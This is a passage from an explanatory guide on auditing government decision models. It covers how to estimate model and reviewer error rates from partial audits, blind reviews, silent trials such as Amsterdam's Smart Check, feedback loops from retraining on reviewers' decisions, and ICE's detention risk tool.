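Random samples serve a different purpose from reviews that target likely mistakes. By law, the Social Security Administration (SSA) must review at least half of the favorable decisions in its main disability programs before they take effect. It uses a predictive model to select from those most likely to be wrong, and a similar method to choose denials for extra review. These reviews should catch more mistakes per file than a random sample, but SSA would overestimate its error rate if it treated the selected files as typical. According to SSA's *Types of Federal Quality Reviews*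 (2026), state offices must correct any deficiencies found in the targeted denial reviews, but these deficiencies do not count against their accuracy rates.

### Deciding the cases again

Before the auditors open a file, someone should remove the model's recommendation, the reviewer's decision and any sign of whether the two agreed. An auditor who knows that the model and reviewer agreed has a reason to expect the decision to be right, and one who sees an override may look for a mistake. Case notes can also reveal the decision, for example by mentioning a phone call about a refusal. The auditors should be qualified to decide such applications themselves, and none of them should receive a file that they originally decided.

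The errors auditors can find depend on how far they investigate. If they reread only what the online form collected, they will see an income of $1,900 for the woman with overtime and confirm her denial. They would have to ask for her payslips to discover the error. The unemployment program does investigate its sampled cases, but this takes much more staff time. Rereading 600 files at 20 minutes each takes 200 hours, while investigating them fully would take 1,800 hours if each case takes three.

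If a benefits agency tried to save money by investigating disagreements thoroughly and skimming agreements, its audit would miss errors shared by the model and the reviewer, which are the reason for sampling agreements. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a similar problem in a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the definitive X-ray test. The researchers judged the other 74 by whether evidence of a clot appeared later. Using a better check for positive results than for negative ones tends to make a test look more accurate.

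Ideally, two auditors decide each file independently and a third tries to settle any disagreement. Some disagreements will remain because the rule is vague, and the agency should report those cases separately. If it counts each one as "right" or "wrong", the model's measured error rate will depend partly on which auditor had the casting vote.

### Estimating the error rates

Suppose the benefit agency's auditors find that the model and the reviewer were both wrong in 12 of the 400 agreements, or 3 percent. Scaling both samples up to the full caseload gives

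model errors = (120/200) × 800 + (12/400) × 9,200 = 480 + 276 = 756

reviewer errors = (80/200) × 800 + (12/400) × 9,200 = 320 + 276 = 596

The model is therefore wrong in about 7.6 percent of cases and the reviewers in about 6 percent. Auditing only the disagreements would have missed more than a third of the model's errors and nearly half of the reviewers'.

Because these are samples, the estimates have a margin of error. Disagreements make up 8 percent of the caseload and agreements 92 percent, so the 95 percent margin for either error rate is

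1.96 × √(0.08² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 200 + 0.92² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 400) = 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. The model's error rate is probably between 5.9 and 9.2 percent, and the 4.8 percent from the disagreements alone falls outside that range.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the agreements. Each model error that the auditors find among the disagreements represents four in the full caseload, but each shared error they find among the agreements represents 23. If the agency could check another 600 files, checking the remaining disagreements would narrow the margin only to about 1.5 points, while checking 600 more agreements would narrow it to about 1.1. Choosing the agreements may be hard to explain to a manager, since the extra auditors would spend nearly all their time confirming correct decisions.

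The estimate is also based on only 12 errors, and statistical corrections for partial verification can be inadequate when researchers find few missed cases. If the auditors had found six shared errors instead of 12, they would have put the model's error rate at 6.2 percent. Even if they had found none, the full caseload could still have contained about 70 shared errors.

The auditors' own mistakes matter most among the agreements too. If they wrongly contradict 2 percent of correct decisions, then in 400 files they will report about eight shared errors that do not exist. Only four of the 12 reported errors might then be real, which would lower the estimate of the model's error rate from 7.6 to 5.7 percent. A second auditor should therefore decide those 12 files again, along with some in which the first auditor found nothing wrong, without knowing what the first one concluded. Without the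 additional files, the second check could only lower the error count and could not find errors that the first auditor missed.

### Results by direction and group

The overall rates can hide large differences between approvals and denials. Suppose the 200 disagreements in the sample were split evenly between the two directions, and the audit produced these results.

| Original answers | All cases | Files checked | Model wrong | Estimated model errors | Estimated reviewer errors |
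|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model denies, reviewer approves | 400 | 100 | 80 | 320 | 80 |
| Model approves, reviewer denies | 400 | 100 | 40 | 160 | 240 |
| Both approve | 8,600 | 374 | 9 | 207 | 207 |
| Both deny | 600 | 26 | 3 | 69 | 69 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | 132 | 756 | 596 |

Sixty percent of the overrides were right. But reviewers were right 80 percent of the time when they changed a denial to an approval, and only 40 percent when they changed an approval to a denial. The agency could reasonably let overrides that grant approval stand and ask a second official to review those that deny it.

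Only 26 of the 400 agreements in the table were denials, so the auditors have very little evidence about how often the model and the reviewer both wrongly refuse someone. Three errors in 26 files are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 2 to 30 percent. Applicants who are denied have the most to lose from a shared error, so the agency should draw a separate, larger sample of agreed denials in its next audit.

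The unemployment program avoids this problem by sampling each type of denial separately. The Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement BAM Denied Claims Accuracy Sample Error Rates Report* (2025) gives figures for "State ZZ", which appears to be a placeholder. In samples of about 130 cases of each type, the improper denial rate is 12 percent for monetary denials, 11 percent for the miscellaneous group and less than 1 percent for separation denials. A state with these results could review its handling of earnings records first and its separation decisions later. NELP's *Workers Denied* (2025), a brief from an American workers' rights group, explains how outsiders can use the data to find the sources of improper denials and examine what a state has done about them.

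A random sample can also include too few files from a small group of applicants. If 5 percent of applicants have foreign documents, a random sample of 400 agreements will include about 20 of their files. The agency would have to oversample these files, and then give each one less weight when it calculates the overall rate.

### How auditors define an error

An agency can draw a proper random sample and still produce a misleading accuracy rate, as the US Board of Veterans' Appeals did. The Board's judges hear appeals from veterans dissatisfied with decisions on their benefits. The judges used no model, so this is evidence about human decisions only. For nearly 15 years, staff attorneys reviewed a random 5 to 10 percent of the judges' draft decisions and wrote to the judge if they found a legal error. The Board reported that 91 to 95 percent of its decisions were accurate.

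Because the selection was random, researchers could test whether the program worked by comparing reviewed cases with unreviewed ones. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, compared nearly 600,000 cases and found that review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. They also found that when the attorneys had passed a decision as free of errors and the veteran appealed to the courts, the case came back to the Board nearly three-quarters of the time (Stanford News, *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System*, 2019).

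This does not mean that three-quarters of the approved decisions were wrong, because veterans choose which decisions to appeal and are more likely to pursue those with visible flaws. The court may also send a case back for a better explanation rather than a different result. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that inadequate explanations made up about three-quarters of the recorded reasons for returning cases. The Board says the court rarely reverses its decisions outright.

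The Board defined errors narrowly. Curda reported that its attorneys looked only for "undebatable" mistakes, out of respect for the judges' discretion. An attorney who spotted a possible error could raise it with the judge only if a majority of the attorneys and their chief agreed at a meeting. In the 2022 fiscal year, the attorneys found such errors in 144 of the 1,779 drafts they sampled from the Board's newer appeals process, an accuracy rate of 91.9 percent. They would presumably have found more if they had counted every decision they disagreed with.

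Social Security had a similar problem decades earlier. GAO's *Social Security Disability* noted that the agency reported 94 percent accuracy, but its reviews were designed to assess errors only when the judgment was clearly wrong. If the benefit agency's auditors also counted only clear errors, they might find 70 model errors among the 200 disagreements and four shared errors among the 400 agreements. The estimated error rate would then fall from 7.6 to 3.7 percent, even though the model had not changed. An agency can avoid this by publishing two figures, one for clear errors and one for all cases that the auditors would have decided differently.

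The Board had little incentive to count more errors. Ho and colleagues concluded that the program was probably ineffective by design, because the goal of reporting high accuracy conflicted with the goal of correcting mistakes. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues), the same researchers argue that the Board used the program to appear accurate to Congress. David Ames had run the office that carried out the reviews. An agency that wants credible results should give the audit to people whose budget and reputation do not depend on what it finds.

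The Board also relied on a single official to calculate the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the work. It had lost the original error data for two of the four years that GAO examined, and could not explain why two versions of its error log differed. Judges could decide whether to act on the attorneys' findings, and the Board did not track whether they fixed the errors before veterans received the decisions.

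### Blind decisions and second reviewers

An agency can get an independent answer during the original review as well as in a later audit. It hides the model's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a first decision, then reveals it and lets the reviewer change that decision. This *blind first decision* shows what the reviewer would have done alone, and any later change shows the model's influence. Reviewers decide these cases as part of their normal work, so the extra time is mostly what they would have saved by deferring to the model.

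The permit agency could use this method to measure deference. If its reviewers decided 500 random applications blind, they would disagree with the model about 12.5 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent in ordinary work. The difference would show that they were letting most of the model's errors through. At 20 minutes a file, the test would take about 167 hours. It would not show whether the model or the reviewer was right in any particular case.

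Reviewers may also behave differently because of the test. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) discuss a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw risk scores only for even-numbered cases. They suggest that a judge who wants to be consistent might ignore the scores, or might start guessing the score when it was hidden. Either would distort the comparison. They base this argument on behavioral models and simulations, not observations of that judge, but the concern also applies to a permit office that shows reviewers only some recommendations. The office could vary the share of hidden recommendations between reviewers, so that analysts can check whether those who see more recommendations follow them more readily.

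In another design, two human reviewers judge the same file without seeing each other's answer or the model's. This doubles the review time, but it shows how often qualified officials disagree with each other. If two reviewers in the benefits office differ on 7 percent of files, a model that differs from reviewers on 8 percent disagrees with them about as often as another reviewer would. If the two reviewers differ on only 1 percent, most of the disagreements with the model need some other explanation. Two reviewers can still make the same mistake, especially if the same person trained them.

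### Test cases with known answers

An agency can also test with invented applications whose correct answers it knows, or with old ones it has fully investigated. Suppose it submits 50 invented applications through its online form, all for people with overtime pay who qualify on their three-month average, and the model recommends denying 45. That is clear proof of a flaw that the model and the reviewers might have shared for years. Using the form is important because the model would recommend approving everyone if staff typed the correct averages directly into it.

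An agency can easily rerun test cases after every software update. Most of the work is in writing good ones, and for a clear income limit this takes little more than arithmetic. Test cases are less useful for a rule such as "needs substantial help at home", where experts may not agree on the answer. The agency can also place test cases in reviewers' ordinary work to see whether reviewers correct a bad recommendation, although those who recognize a test will take more care than usual.

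The error rate on test cases does not estimate the error rate on real applications. The agency chose those 50 applicants because it suspected a problem with overtime, and it may not know how many real applicants are like them. It will also write tests only for problems it has thought of. A random audit can reveal flaws nobody suspected, so test cases cannot replace it.

### Silent trials and Amsterdam's Smart Check

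In a *silent trial*, an agency runs a new model on real applications but does not act on the results. Amsterdam held one for Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for further investigation. An investigation comes before approval or denial, but it could have serious effects because investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations.

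According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city ran a silent trial of the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Most of this gap disappeared after the team changed the weights of different groups in the training data. Without the trial, the city might have discovered the problem only after investigating the wrong people.

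The trial had its own partial verification problem, because the experts investigated only flagged applications. If the model and the original caseworker had both overlooked an incorrect application, it counted as a correct result. The city therefore could not reliably estimate how many incorrect applications the model missed. It could still calculate its preferred measure of fairness, the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it needed to know only which flags were wrong and how many applicants were in each group.

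The choice of measure also determined which group seemed worse off. By Lighthouse's figures, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 percent of all Dutch ones. But among the applicants it flagged, the flag was wrong for 33.3 percent of the non-Dutch and 39.6 percent of the Dutch. Both results are possible because the model flagged non-Dutch applicants much more often. An audit that reports results by group should give both rates, so that readers can see what the agency's preferred rate leaves out.

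After the changes, the city used Smart Check on live applications in 2023. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reported that internal tests had shown a 20 percent improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. In the pilot of nearly 1,600 applications, the model flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, and Dutch applicants and women were now more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city ended the project that November, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for a consulting firm.

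Lighthouse offers a partial explanation for the excess flags. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people, so the model's threshold was probably too low. This does not explain why the bias reversed. A silent trial measures how a model performs on past applications, so an agency that changes the model afterwards should run another trial on new applications before the model goes live.

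Accounts of the pilot differ on whether the city could still compare the model with its staff. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a person reviewing the same applications, while Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening and made a comparison impossible. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, may help reconcile these accounts. It describes an employee checking each application the model had flagged, but the employee knew about the flag, so this was not an independent second screening. If caseworkers had screened even a few hundred applications without seeing the model's results, the city would have kept a basis for comparison.

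The city also admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation, so some of the model's apparent errors may have been cases on which two investigators would have disagreed. The city could have estimated how many by having two investigators independently decide the same sample of cases.

### What reviewers' reasons add

An audit can estimate how often a model is wrong, but it may not explain why. Reviewers can help by giving a reason for each override, either as a *reason code* chosen from a list or as free text. Codes are easy to count, and they can distinguish overrides based on a document that arrived after the model ran from overrides made because the model misread a document it already had. Only the second kind is evidence of a fault in the model. Swedish caseworkers' reasons for their overrides helped in a similar way.

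Free text takes longer to analyze but can reveal problems that nobody thought to put on the list. If 20 reviewers write that an applicant's latest month included overtime, someone may realize that the form is causing the problem. With codes alone, the same cases might be filed under "income" or "other". Reading 800 short notes at two minutes each would take about 27 hours, far less than investigating 800 files.

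Codes that are too broad give an agency little idea of what to fix. Inadequate explanation accounted for three-quarters of the veterans' court's reasons for returning cases to the Board, but that category covers many different problems. Even precise codes may not show why errors changed. In the Board's newer appeals process, mistakes about its own jurisdiction fell from about 20 percent of all errors in fiscal years 2020 and 2021 to 4 percent in 2022, and officials did not know the cause.

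Missing reasons can make the results unreliable. Suppose reviewers give a reason for 500 of the benefit agency's 800 overrides, and 300 of those cite a new document. That is 60 percent of the recorded reasons, but the share of all overrides could be anywhere from 37.5 percent, if none of the 300 unexplained overrides involved a new document, to 75 percent, if all of them did. The missing reasons are unlikely to resemble the recorded ones, because reviewers may skip the question when they are busy or cannot easily justify the decision. For all of the 2020 fiscal year and half of 2022, the Board stopped tracking why the court returned its cases because of staffing problems. The gaps in its records therefore fall in periods when the office was under strain, which may also have affected the quality of its decisions.

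A recorded reason is the reviewer's own account and may be wrong. Auditors should decide the case themselves before reading it, so that a persuasive note does not influence them. They can then check whether overrides made for some reasons are correct more often than others.

Reviewers usually don't record their reasons for agreeing with a model. British immigration officials who use the IPIC tool, for example, have to give reasons only when they reject its recommendations. An agency could also ask for a short explanation in a random sample of acceptances. A reviewer who had already worked out, say, the applicant's average income could write it down in a few seconds, but one who hadn't opened the file would have to open it or leave the explanation blank.

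## What happens when a model is retrained on reviewers' decisions?

An agency can使用 its log of recommendations and final decisions to train a new model. Each reviewed application provides an example, made up of the data on the form and the final decision, which engineers call a *label*. If reviewers saw the old model's recommendations when they made their decisions, the new model will learn some of the old one's mistakes.

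Retraining starts with the log, which should keep each application's data exactly as the model received it. Engineers then choose the labels. The final decision is the easiest choice because every case has one, though an auditor's answer would often be better. Next, they select the cases and decide how much weight to give each. They might drop decisions that predate a change in the law or count a rare type of application several times. They refit the model so that its answers match the labels as closely as possible, test it on cases it has not seen, and release it if it passes. Reviewers then see the new model's recommendations, and their decisions supply the labels for the next round.

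### Three sets of labels

The permit agency's model gives the wrong answer in 1,000 of 10,000 cases, and reviewers accept 60 percent of its recommendations unread. The agency's engineers could train a new model on all the final decisions or only on the overrides. They could also ask reviewers to decide the files without seeing the model's recommendations, and train on those decisions.

| Training set | Labels | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
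|---|---|---|---|
| All final decisions | 10,000 | 860 | 8.6% |
| Overrides only | 500 | 180 | 36% |
| Blind decisions | 10,000 | 650 | 6.5% |

Both full sets have fewer errors than the old model, so a new model that matched either of them would be an improvement. The sets differ more in the kinds of errors they contain than in their error rates, which are 8.6 percent for final decisions and 6.5 percent for blind decisions. Of the 860 wrong final decisions, 680 are the old model's mistakes that reviewers let through. Only 200 of the 650 wrong blind decisions match a mistake by the model, and the other 450 are reviewers' own errors.

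The overrides are an unreliable guide to where the model went wrong, because 180 of the 500 are mistakes by reviewers. A worse problem with training only on the overrides is that every label contradicts the old model. The simplest rule a new model could learn from them is to do the opposite of whatever the old one did, which would make it wrong in 9,000 of 10,000 cases.

Engineers are more likely to keep all the decisions and give the overrides extra weight. If they count each override 10 times, the overrides make up 5,000 of 14,500 weighted cases, and the share of wrong labels rises from 8.6 to 17.1 percent.

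### Repeating the cycle

Suppose the agency retrains the model every year on all final decisions. The model has an error rate *e*, and reviewers accept a share *a* of its recommendations without reading the file. In the files they do read, reviewers correct a share *c* of the model's errors and wrongly reverse a share *f* of its right answers.

Reviewers read a share 1 − a of the files, so they correct c(1 − a) of the model's errors and leave the rest. They also turn f(1 − a) of its right answers into wrong ones. If the new model errs exactly as often as its labels, then

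next error rate = e(1 − c(1 − a)) + (1 − e)f(1 − a)

In the permit example, e is 0.10, c is 0.80, f is 0.05 and a is 0.60. The result is 0.068 + 0.018 = 0.086, or 8.6 percent, which becomes e in the next round.

The error rate stops changing when reviewers introduce as many errors as they correct:

e × c(1 − a) = (1 − e) × f(1 − a)

The factor 1 − a cancels, leaving

e = f / (f + c) = 0.05 / 0.85 = 5.9%

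The limit is also the error rate below which the permit reviewers add more errors than they correct when they read files. The share of files they accept unread does not affect the limit, because they neither correct nor add errors in those files, but a larger share slows the model's approach to it. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by 1 − (1 − a)(c + f), which is 0.15 if reviewers read everything and 0.66 if they accept 60 percent unread.

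| Rounds of retraining | Reviewers read every file | 60% accepted unread | 90% accepted unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 6.5% | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 7.7% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 6.4% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 7.6% |

The model's error rate can also approach the limit from below. If it started at 2 percent, retraining on the same reviewers' decisions would raise it to 3.3 percent in the first year and then toward 5.9 percent. An agency with a very good model and fallible reviewers can therefore make the model worse by retraining it.

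### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that the rules, the mix of applicants and the values of c, f and a stay the same, and that reviewers choose at random which files to skip. It also assumes that the new model has the same error rate as its labels. Real models may not, because they learn patterns and so may pick up consistent mistakes but not scattered ones.

Suppose the permit model wrongly recommends denial for all 1,000 applicants for seasonal permits and is right about everyone else. The new model gives each type of application the most common answer in that type's labels. Blind reviewers would approve 800 of the seasonal applications, so a model trained on their decisions would learn to approve them all. The reviewers' 450 mistakes on other files would be spread too thinly to change the most common answer for any other type, so the new model would make no errors.

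With 60 percent of files unread, reviewers approve only 320 of the seasonal applications. Most of the labels are still "deny", so the new model repeats all 1,000 errors, as does every later version. Reviewers would have to open more than 62.5 percent of the files for most of the labels to be correct. Deference therefore prevents the correction here, rather than only delaying it as in the formula.

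Deference may also grow as the model improves. Suppose reviewers open 40 percent of files in the first year and halve that share every year after. Under the original formula, the model's error rate would level off at about 7.8 percent instead of 5.9. The disagreement rate would fall from 5 percent to 2.3 and then 1.1 percent, and a manager could easily conclude that the model had almost nothing left to learn.

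A mistake that all reviewers share is harder to remove. Suppose 300 of every 10,000 applicants have a foreign certificate that the rules accept, but the staff manual wrongly tells reviewers to reject it. The old model correctly recommends approval. Reviewers reverse every such recommendation they read, so for this group f is 1, c is 0, and the limit f / (f + c) is 100 percent. The formula gives 120 wrong refusals in the first year, 192 in the second and 235 in the third. Deference slows the damage here because unread files get the model's correct answer. Blind decisions would train the new model to refuse all 300 in a single round. Its recommendations would then match the reviewers' decisions, so the log would contain no sign of a problem.

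### Simulations and experiments

Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, describe the cycle more generally by comparing the quality of a model's answers with the quality of the decisions people make with its help. The next version of the model will be better if people improve on its answers and worse if they make them worse. The process can settle at a stable point, where people's changes no longer raise or lower quality. The permit formula has only one such point, but a more complicated relationship between model quality and decision quality can produce several, some much worse than others. Without the true answers, an organization cannot tell which one it has reached.

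To measure this relationship for one task, the researchers recruited 1,408 people online and gave each of them 10 puzzles, in which they had to fill a knapsack with the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. A computer can find the best solution, so the researchers could score every answer. Some participants worked alone, while others saw suggestions from one of six models, whose solutions averaged between 72 and 92 percent of the maximum value.

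People who saw the weakest model's suggestions reached 89.4 percent of the maximum, far better than the model alone. People who saw no suggestions reached 90.9 percent, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. People who saw the best model's suggestions reached 92.6 percent, barely above the model alone. The researchers inferred that an organization could start with any of these models and, after repeated retraining, settle at around 92 percent.

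The researchers did not retrain a model on participants' answers. Because that would have required several successive rounds of experiments, they trained all six models on perfect solutions instead. They acknowledge that models trained on human answers might develop differently. Participants also had an advantage over most reviewers, because the screen showed the value of both their own solution and the model's. Even so, they sometimes submitted the worse of the two. Bonuses for better solutions made no measurable difference, although the researchers tested different bonuses only on people working without suggestions.

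*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) used intensive care records to simulate a model whose predictions influence the labels for its later versions. The feedback increased the rate of false positives by an amount that depended on how much clinicians trusted the model. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) warned that updates can amplify a model's errors, although models need them to keep up with changes in data and policy. A simulation can show how such a loop would work, but not how often it occurs in real hospitals.

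Using later outcomes as labels may not solve the problem. Suppose a score warns that a patient is about to deteriorate, and doctors treat her in time. Her record then shows alarming signs followed by a good outcome, and a new model may learn that patients with those signs are safe. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, found that replacing a score that already guides interventions can lead to miscalibration, where the new score's predicted risks do not match how often the outcome occurs. HealthITAnalytics' *Predictive Models May Negatively Impact the Performance of Future Tools* reported on a study that raised a similar concern about training later models on records of care that an earlier model had influenced.

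Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, suggests that removing outcomes the model may have affected could reduce this contamination. The same problem could arise in child protection, where an investigation may prevent the predicted harm. It matters less for benefits, because the decision does not change the applicant's past income.

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found, in work on image and language models, that retraining can also make a model more useful overall while making a bias worse. A permit office could have the same problem. Suppose 70 percent of applicants in a certain occupation qualify, but nothing on the form shows which ones. The model will be right most often if it recommends approving them all. If reviewers accept 60 percent of these recommendations without checking them and decide the rest correctly, they will approve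 88 percent of the group. The next model will learn from records that overstate how many qualify.

*Data Feedback Loops* found that models were often more stable if they behaved as though they drew answers at random in realistic proportions. Such a model at the permit office would recommend denial for a random 30 percent of applicants whose forms look the same, and the office could hardly defend that to the people it refused.

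### The US immigration detention tool

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed one of its tools to match its users' decisions. Since 2012, the agency has used the tool, called the Risk Classification Assessment, to help decide whether to detain people it arrests. The tool gives points for danger to the public and for the risk that a person will flee. It originally combined the two scores to recommend detention, detention with the option of bond, or release, or it left the choice to a supervisor. Supervisors made the final decision and had to explain any override. The tool used fixed rules and officials changed its scoring by hand, so its history is only an analogy for retraining a machine learning model.

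*Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) draws on scoring rules and internal documents obtained through freedom of information requests and a lawsuit. In February 2013, supervisors were overriding 25 percent of recommendations. The most common reason was expedited removal, a process in which officers can deport someone without a hearing before an immigration judge. The tool was recommending bond for these people, although they were subject to mandatory detention. The second most common reason was a record of driving under the influence. Some field offices automatically detained people with such a record, while others set bond at $25,000.

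Overrides of the first kind pointed to a gap in the tool's rules, and officials fixed it later in 2013 by making the tool recommend detention without bond in those cases. Overrides of the second kind reflected local custom and did not show that the tool had misjudged how dangerous anyone was.

In January 2014, ICE made much broader changes to the scoring. Headquarters said in a memo that the changes would bring the tool closer to the agency's priorities and to the "actual Detain/Release decisions" of its users, and that supervisors would need to override it less often. Previously, the tool could recommend release for someone whose only offense was a recent conviction for drug possession. Under the new scoring, that conviction, or two traffic offenses within five years, raised the danger rating from low to medium and ruled out a release recommendation. Other changes favored release, such as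 fewer points for petty theft and more credit for living with close family.

Evans and Koulish found that ICE had based the harsher scores on supervisors' decisions to detain people with criminal records. ICE had no evidence that people the tool rated as low risk had committed crimes after their release. The researchers asked for the data behind the tool's risk factors and the evidence for the changes, but received nothing that explained where the scores came from.

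Some disagreements disappeared from the records without anyone changing their mind. For many people whose rating rose from low to medium, the tool now left the decision to supervisors. A supervisor who detained one of them was no longer overriding a recommendation to release and no longer had to give a reason.

*The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) studied 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the tool. Between an early version and one used in 2015 and 2016, the share of high-danger cases in which officers objected to the recommendation fell from 17.8 to 1.7 percent. In low-danger cases it fell only from 32.6 to 20.3 percent, which the researchers see as a sign that officers still wanted harsher results. These declines cannot be attributed to the 2014 changes alone, because a 2015 revision tied the scores to new enforcement priorities, and officers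 may also have grown used to the tool.

Officers' overall objection rate also rose from about 4 to almost 14 percent in the months before the 2016 presidential election, while the version of the tool stayed the same. On September 26, the officers' union announced its support for Donald Trump. Officers objected in 26 percent of low-danger cases over about six weeks around the announcement, but in 43.5 percent on the day after it and 53.1 percent the day after that. Daily figures are noisy because there were only about 115 such cases a day, and the estimated effect of the announcement was smaller in a regression analysis. Still, an agency that used that week's decisions as labels could have trained its model partly on the officers' reaction to an election campaign.

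In 2017, ICE stopped its risk assessment tool from recommending release, the recommendation its officers had most often rejected. Hausman, in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that officers had overridden well over half of the recommendations to release and almost none of those to detain, and that after the change actual releases fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent.

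An ICE spokesperson told Vice that officers always make the final decision (*ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*). But Hausman's results indicate that the tool influenced those decisions. If ICE matched the tool to its officers' decisions again, it would partly be matching the tool to its own earlier recommendations. The ACLU, which was on the side that brought the case, says in *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy* that a federal court later found a no-release policy at ICE's New York office unlawful. It describes the 2017 change to the tool as part of that policy.

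### Better labels and alternatives to retraining

The permit agency could ask reviewers to decide a random 2,000 files blind each year and train the model only on those decisions. This would take about 670 hours, or half the reviewing time it already pays for. About 130 of the labels would be wrong, but only 40 of those would repeat the old model's errors. A sample of 2,000 may include too few rare applications, however.

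An option that takes less work is to record which files reviewers open and discard the other 6,000. In the permit example, 6.5 percent of the labels for the 4,000 opened files are wrong, the same share as under blind review. This works only if reviewers pick files at random and seeing the recommendation does not sway them. If they skip files that look simple, the opened files will be harder than average, and the engineers will need to allow for that.

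Adam and colleagues also proposed discarding labels that may be wrong, but it is hard to tell which ones those are. If engineers discarded every label to which the current model assigned a low probability, they would throw away the reviewers' corrections.

Another approach is to train the model only on cases where experts agree. If two permit reviewers decided every file blind and their mistakes were independent, they would agree on about 8,825 of the 10,000 files and both be wrong on 63 of those. The share of wrong labels would fall from 6.5 to 0.7 percent, but the reviewing time would double. The engineers would also lose about a third of the files that the old model got wrong, but only a tenth of the others, so the new model would have fewer examples of the hardest cases. If both reviewers used the same faulty manual, they would both reject the foreign certificates, and those wrong labels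 would stay in the training data.

Retraining may be the wrong remedy if the model lacks information that reviewers have. Suppose 100 benefit applicants all report $1,900 as their latest month's income, and payslips show that 30 of them qualify on their three-month average. A model that uses only the latest month's income can't distinguish between these applicants. Even if it is retrained on perfect labels, it can only deny all of them and be wrong about 30, or approve all of them and be wrong about 70. Adding two boxes to the form for the other months' income would let the agency calculate the average and decide every case correctly.

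When the rule is clear, correcting the system directly is often better than retraining it on reviewers' decisions. If the government raises an income limit, a programmer can change the number the same day. A model that had to learn the new limit from reviewers' decisions would need enough new cases, and any older cases in its training set would bias it toward the old limit. ICE made this kind of direct correction for expedited removal.

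Whatever labels the engineers use for training, they need a separate set of test cases with carefully investigated answers, and they should never train on those cases. If they test on ordinary final decisions instead, they may choose the worse model. In the permit example, the old model errs in a tenth of cases but agrees with 95 percent of the final decisions, partly because reviewers accepted so many of its recommendations unread. A perfect model would agree with only 91.4 percent, because the other 8.6 percent of decisions are wrong, so the engineers would reject it and keep the old model.

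Testing on blind decisions would rank the two models correctly, with the perfect model scoring 93.5 percent and the old one 87.5 percent. But a model would still score higher by copying any mistake that reviewers consistently make. Sühr and colleagues therefore recommend assessing the quality of the human decisions as well. For medicine, they suggest having outside experts confirm diagnoses or following up with patients. A permit agency could do something similar by fully investigating a few hundred random applications and keeping those answers for testing.

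## What can be learned when people review only some cases or cannot overrule the system?

The reviewers in the benefit and permit examples could open any file and change any answer. Many agencies give reviewers a smaller role, either sending them only one kind of recommendation or barring them from changing the result. These arrangements save staff time and can prevent mistakes, but they remove some of the evidence an agency needs to find out how often its system is wrong.

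### Checking only the denials

The audit in the benefit example put the model's errors at 756 in 10,000 cases, of which 389 were false denials and 367 were false approvals. Suppose the agency now shows reviewers only the 1,000 applications that the model would deny, and they decide these cases as they did before. They reverse 400 of the denials, and a thorough audit of the 1,000 files could find all 389 false denials. The agency pays the 367 false approvals without any review.

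The agency makes fewer mistakes when reviewers check only the denials. When they also checked the approvals, they reversed 400 of them but were right in only 160 cases. Leaving the approvals alone lets those 160 false approvals through but avoids 240 false denials, so wrong final decisions fall from 596 to 516. One-sided review can therefore be a sensible way to decide cases, even though it is a poor way to measure a model. The agency knows that one-sided review reduces its errors only because it once audited both approvals and denials.

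One-sided figures can also point in the wrong direction. Suppose a software update makes the model too lenient, and it approves 300 unqualified people it would previously have denied. It now proposes 700 denials, and the same 389 of those are wrong. If reviewers are as skilled as before, they will reverse about 52 percent of the proposed denials, up from 40 percent. A manager would probably conclude that the model had become too harsh and might loosen it further.

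An agency that samples only automatic approvals can find false approvals but not false denials. Its results will therefore improve if the model becomes more cautious. A model that approved only the safest tenth of applicants might pass every check, even if it wrongly denied many of the others.

### Automatic approval in Canada

Canada's tool for visitor records can only approve routine applicants or leave the decision to an officer. When the immigration department, IRCC, compares the tool's results with full human review, it can learn how often the tool approves someone an officer would have refused.

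Suppose such a tool receives 10,000 applications and approves 6,000. Officers decide the other 4,000 and refuse 800. For a quality check, other officers decide 300 of the tool's approvals again, without knowing the tool's decision, and would refuse six. At that rate, about 120 of the 6,000 approvals would be doubtful. The check covers none of the 800 refusals. If a tenth of those were wrong, 80 people who qualified would have lost their permits, and the results of the check would be the same.

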